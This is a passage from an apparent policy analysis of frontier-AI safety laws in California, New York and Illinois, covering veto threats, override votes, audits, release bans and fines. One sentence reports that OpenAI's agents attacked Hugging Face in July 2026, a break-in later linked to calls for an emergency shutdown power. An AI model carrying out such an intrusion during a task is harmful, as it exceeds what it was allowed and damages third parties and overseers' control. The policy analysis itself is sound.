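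A particular veto threat is less reliable evidence. In Cameron and McCarty's account, a president may threaten to veto a bill he would sign, because the threat can win concessions. Hochul presented her December text as final and then gave way on the reporting deadline, the regulator and the fine for repeat violations. If the sponsors had accepted that text, people might now be saying that the 72-hour deadline had to be dropped for the bill to become law.

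Her markup also reveals little about individual clauses, since crossing out an entire bill, like vetoing it, rejects every clause at once. The talks that followed were private. Bragg and Mellins (2024) observe in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* that Albany now negotiates major bills in secret twice, before the vote and after it.

### Could the legislatures have overridden a veto?

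A legislature that can override a veto can enact a bill without the changes the governor demands. In both California and New York, an override requires two-thirds of the members of each chamber.

| Bill | Chamber | Votes needed to override | Votes for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | New York Senate (63 seats) | 42 | 58 |
| RAISE Act | New York Assembly (150 seats) | 100 | 119 (reported) |
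| SB 1047 | California Assembly (80 seats) | 54 | 48 |
| SB 53 | California Assembly (80 seats) | 54 | 57 |
| SB 53 | California Senate (40 seats) | 27 | 29 |

SB 1047 passed the Assembly with too few votes to override a veto, but the RAISE Act passed both houses with more than enough. An override would have failed only if at least 17 of the act's Senate supporters or 20 of its reported Assembly supporters had withdrawn their support. In Cameron and McCarty's model, Hochul could not have stopped print B, because the legislators whose votes would decide an override had already voted for it.

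She could stop it in practice because New York's legislature almost never overrides a governor. In Gotham Gazette's *New York and the Veto–Proof Legislature*, written after the 2020 election, the political scientist Gerald Benjamin finds no successful override between 1872 and 1976 and none after 2006. In 2018 the Senate voted unanimously to override a veto of a kindergarten funding bill, but Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie declined to follow, even though the Assembly had also passed the bill unanimously. Congress, by contrast, tried to override about half of presidents' regular vetoes in the decades after the Second World War, and about 45% of the attempts succeeded, according to Cameron.

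Heastie called overrides "nuclear options" in City & State's *Democrats in the NY Legislature have supermajorities. They aren't using them* (2024). The political consultant Hank Sheinkopf said there that legislators need the governor's agencies to get things done for their constituents, and that an override embarrasses her in public. New York Focus adds that the year's vetoes arrive just before legislators negotiate the state budget with her. Another consultant, Jake Dilemani, however, doubted that Hochul would retaliate.

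An override was harder in 2025 because Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats, according to Ballotpedia's *2025 New York legislative session*, one fewer than an override requires. Cozen O'Connor's *NYS Legislative Session Concludes 2025* (2025) called an override unlikely for that reason. The RAISE Act's sponsors needed only one Republican vote, and two Republicans had cosponsored the bill. But supporting the bill in June did not commit either of them to overriding a veto in January.

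California has a similar custom of rarely overriding vetoes. The Los Angeles Times column *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018) dates the last successful overrides to 1979 and 1980. In 2015, Governor Jerry Brown vetoed a bill on experimental drugs that had passed 76–2 and 40–0, and the legislature let the veto stand. The column quotes the historian Alex Vassar, who wrote that legislators see an override vote as "a significant insult to the governor".

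No published account of SB 1047 or the RAISE Act mentions a plan to override a veto. Hochul did not veto the RAISE Act, so the legislature never had the chance to override her. Any claim that the bill could become law only on her terms therefore assumes that the legislature was unwilling to override a veto, even though it appeared to have the votes. A sponsor who could credibly promise an override would face different terms.

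### Four bills and three governors

Illinois is the most useful comparison because its governor signed a frontier AI law with yearly audits, which California and New York had both dropped from their bills.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of a rewrite | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |
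| Main binding provisions the legislature passed | Release ban, shutdown, audits, reasonable care, cloud checks | Duty to follow the company's own framework | Release ban, safeguards | Audits |
| Earlier state laws on frontier AI | None | None | SB 53 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| OpenAI's position | Opposed | Wanted compliance with other regimes to count | Praised the deal after the signing | Supported |
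| Start of audits | 2026 | Cut (would have been 2030) | Cut before the vote | 2028 |

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own frameworks. SB 53's auditors would have done something close to this, so the comparison is fairly direct. The article wrongly says that New York's bill lost its audit requirement in the months after the vote.

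Illinois shows that a governor can sign an audit requirement into law despite industry lobbying. Ninia Linero, a representative of the trade group TechNet, told a committee on May 20, 2026 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Springfield Business Journal. TechNet's coalition had raised similar objections to another audit bill in California the year before. The Illinois bill nevertheless passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

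Several other things had changed, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and tried to limit SB 53. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, welcomed New York's law as "a real step towards forging a national standard". A company that already publishes a framework for two states gives up little by publishing the same one in a third, and it may mind an audit less if its competitors must undergo one too. The two companies' support may have mattered more in Illinois than anything in the bill's text.

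The start date alone cannot explain the result, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists January 1, 2028 as the date for the first audits, two years earlier than SB 53's date. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the framework duties also take effect in the second of the law's two waves, so Illinois companies have more time to prepare for both.

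The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain Pritzker's signature, because he signed on July 6 and OpenAI's agents attacked on July 11. The break-in may explain why New York reopened the question in September, when Hochul said that the state should study an emergency shutdown and that its law could be stronger. Even if she would have refused a stronger law in December 2025, she would not necessarily refuse one now.

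Nobody can isolate the effect of one clause from three governors and four bills, because no two bills differ in only one provision and the later bills benefited from the earlier ones. San Francisco Public Press and Transformer both cite surveys without giving the wording of the questions, so the results can't show whether voters would have noticed the loss of an audit or a release ban.

### First step or template

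One argument for accepting a modest law is that it makes a stronger one easier to pass. Thomas Woodside, whose organization co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that transparency rules are an "evidence-generating policy" that helps lawmakers target later ones. SB 53 includes some provisions for this. From January 2027, state agencies must report to the legislature each year on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, and recommend changes to the definitions that decide which companies the law covers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

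Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, also thought SB 53 was worth having. He told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies more, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", especially without federal leadership. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores made the argument in political terms when he called SB 53 "merely a first step".

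The case against accepting the cuts is that weak text can spread from one state to another. In September 2025, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, criticized SB 53 for its narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights and contrasted it with the RAISE Act's broader one. Three months later, Hochul and the sponsors replaced New York's stronger definition, which the legislature had already passed, with California's.

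Illinois modelled its act "in significant part" on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws set the revenue threshold at $500 million, and Illinois adopted New York's maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. But Illinois also added the audit requirement, so following the other two laws did not keep it from going further.

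The two arguments conflict most directly over evidence. Woodside's argument works only if a disclosure law produces the information that a stronger law would need. SB 53 would have produced more of that information with the audits, the public summaries of internal-use risks and the reports of harmless thefts that Wiener removed in September 2025. These cuts weakened the law and made it less useful as a first step. A sponsor who has to give something up could therefore give up penalties or coverage before reports, because later legislatures can raise a fine more easily than they can recover information about incidents that nobody recorded.

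Since 2025, the first-step argument has had one clear success, in a state that had made no cuts of its own. A later state can sometimes go further because it starts from a finished text. California and New York have yet to reverse any of their cuts. California's legislature considered audits again in 2026 but chose not to require them, and New York's proposals for a stronger act were still bills in November.

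Federal law could decide the matter. President Trump's December 2025 order called for a minimally burdensome national standard, and some people had already suggested SB 53 as its basis. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same laws as part of an emerging patchwork. If Congress copied the duties that the three laws share and barred states from adding to them, Illinois would lose its audit and the weakest common text would become permanent. If Congress set only a minimum, states could keep adding. SB 53 already bars additions on a small scale, since its September amendments stopped California's cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models.

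Nobody can say whether a stronger California law would have led Congress to a stronger standard or made it more eager to override the states. A sponsor worried about this can at least avoid a clause that blocks other governments from regulating, and can ask for a required review of the law after a set period.

### A judgement on each provision

Removing the release ban is the cut most likely to have been necessary for enactment, at least in New York. Two governors received bills with a ban, and neither accepted it. Hochul conceded several other terms in December 2025 but not this one. A bill with the ban would probably not have become law in New York that year. The main doubt is that there is no account of how hard the sponsors fought for the ban, or of whether she would have vetoed the bill over that clause alone. The California evidence is weaker, since Newsom never mentioned the ban and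 Wiener did not propose a second one. No governor has yet considered a narrower version, such as a ban tied to a company's own capability thresholds.

Some reduction in liability was probably necessary for enactment in both states, but it is much less clear that the whole general duty to take care had to go. Newsom's expert group avoided the issue of liability, Transformer called it the most controversial part of SB 1047, and Newsom signed a bill only after the duty had been removed. New York also repealed its duty to have appropriate safeguards. However, nobody offered either governor a milder form of the duty, such as Anthropic's proposal to judge a company's framework only after a catastrophe.

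The evidence doesn't show that the bills needed such small fines to become law. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million but then accepted $3 million for repeat violations, so $1 million was not her limit. Print B's fines of $10 million and $30 million may have exceeded it, but the public record doesn't show the highest fine she would have accepted. In California, the drop from $10 million to $1 million met opponents' concerns, and there is no sign that Newsom insisted on it. Tsalidis, who wanted a stronger law, thought even a small fine was better than none, since companies would otherwise have no reason to comply.

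Dropping outside audits was probably not necessary to get a law enacted in California, although it may have made Newsom's signature likelier. His own experts favoured outside evaluation, the clause would not have applied until 2030, and Illinois later enacted a similar one. Ball estimated that SB 53 had a 75% chance of becoming law, but his estimate appeared at about the time Wiener dropped the audit, and it isn't clear which version he had in mind. Newsom's staff also took part in the September talks, so they may have objected to the audit privately. In New York, the sponsors dropped audits before the vote, so Hochul never had to decide on them. The sponsors may have feared her reaction or run out of time.

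The shutdown duty has never been tested in a narrower bill. It was vetoed with the rest of SB 1047, Wiener left it out of SB 53, and New York never proposed it. Because SB 1047 was a large bill, its veto doesn't show that Newsom would have rejected the duty on its own. His recent interest in kill switches suggests that he might accept one now, but the incidents of 2026 may have changed his mind since 2024. There is even less evidence about the cloud-customer checks. Anthropic disliked them, but no governor has commented on them, and no sponsor has proposed them again in a narrower bill.

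The claim that the cuts were needed for enactment fails for a dedicated regulator. Wiener removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 in August 2024, and Newsom still vetoed the bill. New York's sponsors gained a new office in their negotiations with Hochul, and she signed the RAISE Act. The claim also fails for whistleblower protection, which California kept in SB 53, the law Newsom signed. Bores said it was removed from New York's bill because existing labour law already covered most of it.
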